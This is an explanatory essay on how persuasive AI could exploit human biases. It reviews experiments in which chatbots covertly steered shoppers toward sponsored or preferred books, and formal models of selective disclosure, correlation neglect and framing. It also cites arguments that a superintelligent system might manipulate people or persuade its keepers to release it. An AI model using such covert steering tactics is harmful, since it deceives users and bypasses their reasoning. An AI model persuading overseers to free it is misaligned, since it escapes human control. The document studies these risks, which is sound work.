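# How a persuasive AI could exploit human cognitive biases and social instincts

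## Ideal reasoning, biases, persuasion and manipulation

People depart from ideal reasoning in predictable ways, and they have social habits, such as returning favours and going along with the majority, that help them live in groups. Anyone who knows these tendencies can use them to change what other people believe or do. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this kind of influence between humans for decades. Large language models, which are AI systems that can write text and hold a conversation, make it possible to automate such influence.

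In a January 2024 experiment, for example, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*) used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 as the adviser in a mock bookshop that stocked two novels by Haruki Murakami. For one group of shoppers, they instructed it to favour *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, and to keep that preference secret. One shopper wrote that they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The chatbot acknowledged that this pointed to the other book, *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky, but it recommended a change from the shopper's usual genres and asked whether they didn't find that exciting. When the shopper agreed, the chatbot complimented their "adventurous spirit" and offered it as a reason to pick *Norwegian Wood*. The shopper then asked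 about *Kafka on the Shore*, and the chatbot described it at length but added that its loose ends might frustrate people who like neat conclusions. The shopper chose *Norwegian Wood* and thanked the chatbot for its help.

The chatbot here is the persuader, and the shopper is the target. Persuasion in the broad sense is any influence through communication that aims to change what someone believes or does. Werner and colleagues told the chatbot not to lie, and they told all participants that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants did not know which books the seller preferred. About 39% of the 528 participants noticed no steering, and the direction of the steering determined the choice of roughly 36%. The purchase was hypothetical, so a poor choice cost them no money.

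### Ideal rationality and departures from it

Ideal rationality means holding coherent probabilities, updating them by Bayes' rule and choosing by expected utility. Probabilities are coherent when they obey the laws of probability: a shopper who is 30% sure of a claim must be 70% sure of its denial. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and its simplest form uses odds:

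new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a shopper choosing between two books is 30% confident that she would enjoy *Norwegian Wood* more, which is odds of 3 to 7. An adviser recommends it. She assumes that the adviser is neutral and that a neutral adviser recommends this book to 80% of the customers it suits better and to 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises her odds to 12 to 7 and her confidence to 63%. If she cares only about enjoyment, she now switches to *Norwegian Wood*. If she had known that the adviser recommends it to everybody, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have stayed at 30%. If she had thought the adviser equally likely to be neutral or to recommend it to everybody, the ratio would have been 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5,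 and her confidence would have risen to 39%.

An ideal reasoner makes no error of reasoning in any of these cases. A hidden goal can still mislead her, because it leaves her with a wrong estimate of how strong a recommendation is as evidence.

Real people also make mistakes when they have the right information. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from ideal rationality in judgement or choice. Persuaders can use biases because they are predictable, whereas random errors would push as many people away from the persuader's goal as towards it. Many biases come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but fail in predictable cases. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began modern research on heuristics and biases around 1970. Their 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* traced a range of errors about probability to a few heuristics, such as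 judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

A social instinct is an evolved or early-developing tendency that helps people live in groups. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised a set of these tendencies in *Influence* (1984), after training among salespeople and fundraisers to learn their methods. He grouped the methods under six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof (taking other people's behaviour as a guide), liking, authority and scarcity. The bookshop conversation shows signs of two of them. The compliment encourages liking, and the next message uses the shopper's early agreement to try new things as a commitment. One transcript can't show whether either of them changed the outcome.

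### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes acceptable from harmful influence by the process used. Persuasion is rational when the persuader's goals are transparent and the target receives relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with room to deliberate. It succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation influences a decision by deliberately bypassing or degrading the target's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting information. Deception, deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging alters the setting in which the person chooses. A bookseller deceives a customer by falsely claiming that a rival novel is out of print,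 coerces the customer by blocking the door until they pay, and nudges them by putting the favoured novel beside the till.

Researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the communication researcher Simon (2026) reserves it for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The DeepMind study builds on the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, where El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) use the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to distinguish in practice because many conversations contain both.

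Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open, and someone who discovers manipulation afterwards feels played. The definition fits the bookshop example well, but Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that it fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure badly. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is mostly a failed attempt at hidden influence, and that a target who sees the tactic can take account of it. The second claim is too optimistic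 as a general rule, because the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is happening and gives in anyway.

Noggle's own proposal, the Mistake Account, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing, while pressure induces a choice against the target's better judgement. The account covers both Iago and the teenager, although it remains open whether pressure works through weakness of will. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will succeed and treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary.

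For studying AI persuaders, a sufficient working definition of manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. Secrecy often helps but is not essential.

Some cases stay borderline on any of these accounts. The encyclopedia entry describes a surgeon who must tell a patient the risks of an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose surgery more often when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. The two figures carry the same information, so an ideal reasoner would respond to them identically. Yet a surgeon who leads with the survival rate has told the truth, withheld nothing and may want only the patient's good. Defenders of such framing add that she has to put one figure first. Noggle answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump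 a rival out of the door on purpose. This seems right, since the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse deliberate influence, but it doesn't settle whether choosing the more reassuring wording is manipulation or good bedside manner.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves a process harm, because it subverts the target's deliberation, but that it causes an outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is against the target's interests. The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower view, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

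### Two routes to a changed mind

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in their elaboration likelihood model that messages change attitudes by two routes. People on the central route think carefully about the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on quick cues, such as who is speaking. In their model, people take the central route when the issue matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to examine the message closely.

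Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on undergraduates, who heard a case for making students sit a comprehensive examination. The experimenters varied the arguments, the source and the personal stakes. According to JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, the strong version cited results from universities that had adopted such an exam, while the weak one offered anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic post. Some students were told that the message came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and others that a class at a local high school had written it. The quality of the arguments influenced students more than the source did when the exam would affect them personally, but the source mattered more when it would not.

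Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern for products in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. When they showed students a magazine advertisement, strong arguments mattered more to those with a stake in the product, while celebrity endorsers mattered more to those without one. Similarly, Chaiken (1980) found that less involved participants were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes formed on the central route also tend to last longer and resist counter-arguments better. A persuader who wants a lasting change therefore has reason to supply arguments.

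Persuasion through either the central or the peripheral route can be rational or manipulative. Trusting an expert is often sensible, since a competent body is more likely to endorse a true claim than a false one. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and argued for a single route, on which a speaker's expertise and arguments both serve as evidence. Careful thought, meanwhile, does not protect people from an invented statistic they cannot check. A persuader can therefore mislead attentive people with false claims and inattentive people with empty cues, and an experiment that aims to explain an AI persuader's success has to distinguish between these two methods.

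### Where a persuasive AI gets its goal

A persuasive AI is a system that works to change what its users believe or do. The goal usually comes from an operator, the company or person who deploys the system and writes its standing instructions, which users normally do not see. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave five leading models such instructions. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose a book from a catalogue of real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When they told a model to promote these books, 61.2% of participants chose one, and the five models did not differ significantly. When the instructions also told the model to conceal its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and participants were even worse at identifying which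 books the model had promoted.

A goal can also be a side effect of training. Werner and colleagues note that a model whose training data over-represent some products may steer users towards those products without anyone intending it. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns from feedback, trying out variations of a digital platform and keeping whatever raises engagement. It could settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Some philosophers answer that manipulation needs no intention, while others say that such software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's view seems the most useful for AI. He holds that to manipulate is to influence someone without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. By that standard, a system can manipulate without any wish to mislead.

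Finally, a system might persuade people in pursuit of a goal that it acquired in training and that neither its developer nor its operator chose. Writers discussed this possibility well before capable chatbots existed. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a superintelligent system that gets physical work done by finding someone online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed social manipulation among six abilities that could give a machine a decisive strategic advantage, and noted that a confined system might use it to persuade its keepers to release it. Both reasoned from what a much more capable system could do, without experiments on real AI persuaders. In both bookshop studies, the researchers supplied the goal, so the results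 are evidence of how well a model pursues an assigned goal but not of whether it would form its own.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

People's opinions can shift without any persuasion, for example because someone asks them twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants either to meet the persuader or to join a control group that does not. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who talked to the AI average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points. The effect was about that size in perhaps the largest public study so far, which had more than 42,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Simon compares it to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it. An average of 10 points can mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in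 five moved by 50 points and the rest not at all.

What each study measured depends on what its control group did. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that favoured one side, so their comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Salvi and colleagues compared choices of books rather than ratings, and built up the treatment in steps. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected from chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant increase. Nearly all of the rise to 61.2% therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than the chat format. Werner and colleagues had no neutral group. They compared two groups steered in opposite directions, so their 36% combines both effects and can't show how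 strong either one was.

Researchers also look for signs that persuaded people mean what they say. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, and the researchers infer that the models produced genuine conviction. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a null result, given that most people in every group took the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that a model had tried to persuade.

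The size of a persuasive effect shows how much people's views or choices changed, but not why. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and separately count how often the model uses manipulative cues. Salvi and colleagues coded the tactics in their transcripts and found that outright fabrication was rare. Adding caveats to rival books and describing those books flatly were more strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book than tailoring the pitch to the shopper was. Because the experimenters did not assign tactics at random, the association may partly reflect which shoppers were easier to persuade. Even if it is causal, it does not show whether the models persuaded people by argument or by exploitation, since the same caveat can fairly warn one shopper and distract another.

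## How a reasoner's errors can be turned to someone else's profit

A bias harms people only when it affects a decision. Decision theorists have worked out the extreme case, in which a person's beliefs or preferences conflict so badly that an opponent can take money from them whatever happens. Economists have found that a persuader can often steer even people who reason perfectly.

### Dutch books and money pumps

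A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who is 51% confident that a statement is true and also 51% confident that it is false. She will therefore pay 51 cents each for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the statement is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Each price seems fair to her, and the problem is visible only when the tickets are considered together. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

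If someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. This result, known as the Dutch book theorem, goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if the odds obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

People who update their beliefs incorrectly can also be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example with three bets spread over time, adapted here to a medical test. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her test will come back positive. Her present beliefs imply that a positive result should leave her 50% sure that she is ill, but she would overreact and become 60% sure. A bookmaker who knows this sells her, for 2 cents, a ticket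 that pays 10 cents if the test is positive. He also buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she is ill, and this second deal is cancelled if the test is negative.

If the test is negative, she loses 2 cents. If it is positive, she gains 8 cents on the test, and the bookmaker sells the illness ticket back to her at her new price of 60 cents. That is 10 cents more than she sold it for, so she loses 2 cents overall, whether or not she is ill. The bookmaker only has to predict correctly how she will react to the news, and needs no medical knowledge.

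A money pump similarly exploits inconsistent preferences, through a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person making them but together are certain to leave that person worse off. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the victim is an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the grander title matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the title. The dean gives him the full professorship, then takes a $20 bribe to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to return him to the full professorship, leaving him $60 poorer in the job he started with.

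Such cycles of preference can arise innocently. A coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one sugar lump, so for her health she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she likes three better.

An academic who foresaw the whole sequence would stop early by keeping the assistant post. He would know that if he took the associate post, he would then pay to get the full professorship back. Taking the associate post would therefore amount to swapping the assistant post for a full professorship at a price, which he doesn't want to do.

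Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The dean now begins by offering to let the academic keep the full professorship for good if he pays $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The academic can foresee that he would take the assistant post if it were offered, and that he would therefore accept the associate post when offered that. Refusing to pay would thus leave him an associate professor. He prefers to be a full professor with $20 less, so his foresight leads him to pay for a post he already had.

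### A dominated choice that most people make

Few people quote odds to bookmakers, but many choose combinations that are plainly worse than ones they turn down. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then answer both. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Altogether 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Adding up the amounts gives the following totals:

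| Combination | Share choosing it | Result with 25% probability | Result with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | 73% | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | 3% | win $250 | lose $750 |

The combination few people chose is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose it.

The $10 comes from the decision about gains. A 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, so anyone who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 of average winnings to avoid risk. In the decision about losses, both options cost $750 on average, and most people took the risky one even though its average was no better. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of choice under risk, predicts this caution about gains and risk-taking about losses. An opponent who could give people the sure gain and the risky loss in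 exchange for the other combination would make $10 every time, provided a single draw settled both gambles.

The pattern persisted with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and let one participant in ten play for real, and 60% still chose the worse combination, while 6% chose the better one. None of these people had false information. They chose badly because they considered the decisions separately, and a persuader who controls how choices are presented to the target can encourage that.

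### Steering a target who makes no errors

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can steer a coherent person, even one who knows the persuader's goal. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants convictions tries to persuade a judge who wants correct verdicts. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results.

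Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and it clears the remaining 40. An incriminating result is 7/3 times more probable if the defendant is guilty, so the judge's odds move as follows:

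3/7 × 7/3 = 1, or a 50% chance of guilt

That is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. In 60 of 100 cases she ends up 50% sure of guilt, and in the other 40 she ends up at zero, which averages 30%. The prosecutor still gains, because she convicts once her belief reaches 50%, and lowering it from 30% to zero does him no harm, since she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

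Listening leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have been if she had acquitted everybody. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right every time.

A persuader can therefore change what people do on a large scale using only true reports, even if those people have no biases. So a large effect on choices is not, by itself, evidence that an AI persuader exploited a weakness. But if a persuader raises people's average confidence across many claims that are true only as often as people first assumed, those people must be making some mistake, if only about how the persuader selects evidence.

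Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a finding. Most persuaders can hide findings, and selective disclosure is the practice of telling the target only the true things that help. Suppose that a trial of a food supplement comes out favourable 60% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it does not. A buyer starts at 50%. The seller runs ten trials and tells her about three favourable ones. What she should conclude depends on what she knows about his methods:

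| What the buyer knows | Her confidence that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| The seller ran only these three trials | 77% |
| He ran ten and would mention three favourable ones if he had them | 54% |
| He ran ten and would mention every favourable one | 16% |

The figure is only 54% because ten trials would produce at least three favourable results 83% of the time even if the supplement were useless, compared with 99% of the time if it worked. A buyer who knows that the seller would mention every success can infer that the other seven trials failed. If she wrongly believes that he ran only three trials, she will greatly overestimate the supplement, even though everything he told her was true. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did something similar when they added caveats about books that competed with the sponsored ones.

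A persuader who designs evidence also needs to know what the target believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge updates correctly and convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the guilt rate could be as low as 20% or as high as 70%. It would be 20% if every convicted defendant had a 50% chance of being guilty and every acquitted one was certainly innocent, and 70% if every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and every acquitted one had about a 50% chance of being guilty. A persuader who can hold a conversation can more easily learn what the target believes by asking.

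### What an error adds

Suppose that someone is 50% confident of a claim and hears one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds go from even to 3 to 1, and her confidence rises to 75%. Two more sources then repeat the same evidence. They may be newspapers running the same agency story, or fake accounts that one operator controls. The repetitions add no new evidence, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats the three sources as independent, she multiplies her odds by 3 three times, reaches 27 to 1 and becomes about 96% confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

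De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extended Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis to targets who make mistakes of this kind. Many of the mistakes fit a rule with two exponents, which for a claim that is either true or false reads:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

An ideal reasoner has both exponents equal to 1. If α is below 1, the target gives too little weight to her prior knowledge, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If β is below 1, she gives too little weight to the new evidence. Someone who treats K copies of a report as independent evidence behaves as if β were K. De Clippel and Zhang also consider the conservative target, whose belief moves only part of the way toward the correct answer.

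These rules change the prosecutor's results considerably. In each row of the table, he chooses the investigation that is best for him given how the judge updates, and the prior probability of guilt is still 30%.

| How the judge updates | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Moves half as far as she should | 43 | 13 |
| Correctly | 60 | 30 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 76 | 46 |
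| Takes three copies of the report as independent | 83 | 53 |
| Takes ten copies as independent | 94 | 64 |

A judge who counts three copies as independent is right in only 47 cases out of 100. She would have been right in 70 if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. Listening to him therefore harms her, which on average can't happen to a judge who updates correctly. More copies harm her further. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a persuader can get close to his ideal outcome when his audience shows correlation neglect.

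Errors in reasoning do not always help the persuader. A conservative judge, who updates too little on new evidence, is harder to manipulate than an ideal one. De Clippel and Zhang observe that the worst target is a stubborn person who never updates, and the best is a gullible one who adopts whatever belief the persuader suggests.

A bias can even leave the person who has it better off. Suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and she can get 0.6 elsewhere. If she reasons ideally, the seller does best by recommending the product whenever its value exceeds 0.2. Recommended products are then worth 0.6 on average, so she buys them all, including the half worth less than 0.6. But suppose she is prejudiced against the product, and her estimate always ends up a third of the way from the correct figure towards 0.2. To persuade her, the seller must then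 recommend the product only when its value exceeds 0.6, so she buys exactly when it is worth more than her alternative.

A persuader can partly overcome conservatism by spreading out his evidence. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that giving information in steps often helps against a conservative reasoner but never against an ideal one. Suppose a target thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, and always moves half as far as she should. Conclusive proof, given all at once, takes her to 65%. If the persuader first gives her evidence that should take her to 50%, she moves to 40%, and the proof then takes her to 70%. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also treats gradual disclosure as especially important when targets depart from Bayes' rule. Conversation suits this method better than a single advertisement because it already happens in steps.

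### Supplying the interpretation

A persuader can also change how a target interprets the evidence without changing the evidence itself. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an investor judging an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts out considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In the example, the entrepreneur's true chance of success is the same for every startup, so the investor should give the sixth a 4/7, or 57%, chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure and that only the last three startups count. If the investor accepts this, her forecast rises to 80%.

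In the theory, the investor accepts whichever account makes the known facts more probable. If the success rate is constant, this exact sequence of results has a probability of 1.7%. Under the story of a fresh start, the probability is 8.3%, nearly five times as high, because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing where the failures ended. The investor therefore accepts the false story, even if someone else tells her the true one.

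An ideal reasoner would also consider how plausible a fresh start was beforehand, and would allow for the other points at which the entrepreneur could have claimed it happened. If she had thought there was a 10% chance of a fresh start, equally likely to fall at any of the four points between startups, her forecast would rise only to about 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor does neither. She also can't come up with her own interpretations, and she doesn't trust a story less because its source is biased. These are strong assumptions, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold when targets are more sceptical or average over several stories.

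The facts still limit what a persuader can claim. A story that makes the facts unsurprising can't change beliefs much, since people have little reason to revise their views after seeing what they expected. Nobody can convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw, since ordinary players make free throws all the time. A persuader can claim more when the data are noisy, and a longer record may help him by offering more places to find a pattern. When his targets start from different beliefs, he also does better with private messages than with a public one, because a story that works on one target may fail on another. An AI system that talks to each user separately could use this advantage.

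A persuader may also influence how the target interprets the persuader's messages. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen model this in *Strategic Interpretations*, and de Clippel and Zhang note that a sender with this influence can sometimes persuade the target completely.

### Whether people notice the loss

Critics of these arguments reply that real people don't passively let someone take all their money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker and can always refuse to bet.

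Experiments on preference reversal support part of the reply. In a preference reversal, someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but puts a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose she values the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. An opponent sells her the long shot for $6, lets her exchange it for the safer bet she prefers, and buys that back for $4, leaving her $2 poorer. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people through losing cycles of this kind whenever their answers were inconsistent. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) recount in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the participants quickly learned to give answers nobody could exploit, and applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry and Shogren later found that hypothetical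 money pumps taught people much the same lesson without real losses.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, proved that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people resist confidence tricks mainly through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep. That seems right, so the formal arguments prove only that an incoherent person has a weakness someone could exploit, not that anyone will find it or that the person will keep falling for the same trick.

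But Chu and Chu's participants had unusually good conditions for learning. They lost money within minutes of making a mistake, and again each time they repeated it. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets where nobody was exploiting their inconsistent choices, and found that preference reversal did not fade, although the gap between buying and selling prices did. Their explanation of how markets discipline people implies that people correct only the mistakes that lose them money. A bidder who overvalues an item but loses the auction pays nothing, so she has no reason to change.

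People are therefore unlikely to notice a loss that appears only when they add up separate decisions, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, or one that they could detect only by seeing what they would otherwise have chosen. A shopper who takes a chatbot's recommendation sees the book she bought but not the advice a neutral assistant would have given. Losses are also hard to notice when they arrive long after the conversation or consist of a false belief that nobody corrects. If each target meets the persuader only once, they can't learn from repetition, even though a system that talks to thousands of people can learn what works.

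## Biases in judging evidence and making choices

The formal models describe errors that a persuader could exploit, but only experiments can show which errors people actually make. Psychologists have proposed well over a hundred biases. Five groups matter especially to a persuader who works by choosing words and presenting options: framing and loss aversion, anchoring, availability and repetition, confirmation bias, and defaults.

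Some famous findings in this field have not held up. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated 13 published effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, a project usually called Many Labs 1. They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. When d is 0.5, about 69% of one group score above the other group's average. Six of their effects bear on persuasion:

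| Effect | Original d | Many Labs 1 d |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Asking whether to "allow" or "forbid" something | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Describing outcomes as gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Sunk cost (sticking with something already paid for) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Seeing a national flag | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Seeing a picture of money | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The original anchoring experiment used a different design, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones. Two earlier findings clearly failed to replicate in Klein and colleagues' study. One was that Americans became more conservative after seeing photographs with their flag in them, and the other was that a faint picture of $100 bills behind a questionnaire made people more supportive of the existing social system. Klein and colleagues also found that results differed little between laboratory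 and online participants, which matters here because chatbots reach people online.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested 28 published findings with 15,305 participants, and 15 replicated. Those that failed included the claims that copying out a story about an unethical act makes people want cleaning products and that a hard-to-read typeface makes them reason more carefully. A persuader who relied on faint cues like these would probably achieve nothing. The effects that replicate mostly depend on something the target reads and uses, such as a number, a description or a preselected option.

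### Framing and loss aversion

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently between the same options because the description has changed. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman asked students in 1981 to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. The first programme would save 200 of them for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the first programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the first programme.

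Prospect theory explains the reversal by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and not as final totals. The word "saved" invites a comparison with everybody dying, and the word "die" a comparison with everybody living. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much a gain or loss of size x matters to people:

value of a gain = x^0.88

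value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent is below 1 because each further dollar, or life, adds less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than an equal gain. Applying the formula to the disease problem, and multiplying each value by its probability, gives these results:

| Description | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 |
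| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −439 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −418 |

The certain programme has the higher value in the first row and the gamble in the second, as the students' choices suggest. The preference reverses because the exponent makes 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400. Loss aversion plays no part, since the 2.25 multiplies both numbers in the second row.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a prize they would need to accept a bet with an even chance of winning it or losing $100, and the median answer was $202. A seller can use this by choosing what counts as the normal price. If a shop charges $100 for cash and $103 for cards, it can call the difference a discount for cash or a surcharge for cards. Customers pay the same amounts either way, but by Tversky and Kahneman's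 formula, the surcharge weighs 2.25 times as much as the discount.

The 1992 figures are a rough guide. They are medians from 25 graduate students who received a flat fee and made hypothetical choices, and the formula implies that people would demand about $251, not $202, to risk losing $100. But later research supports the general picture. In 2024, Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 papers and found an average of about 2. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices behind the original theory with some 4,000 people in 19 countries and found most of the same patterns, though they were often weaker.

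Under the full theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the 1992 experiment, the median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance at only $78. Participants would also accept a certain loss of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. This helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. People react less predictably to very small probabilities, which they may exaggerate or ignore. A persuader who brings up a remote danger can therefore move the target from ignoring it to exaggerating it, even when the stated probability is accurate.

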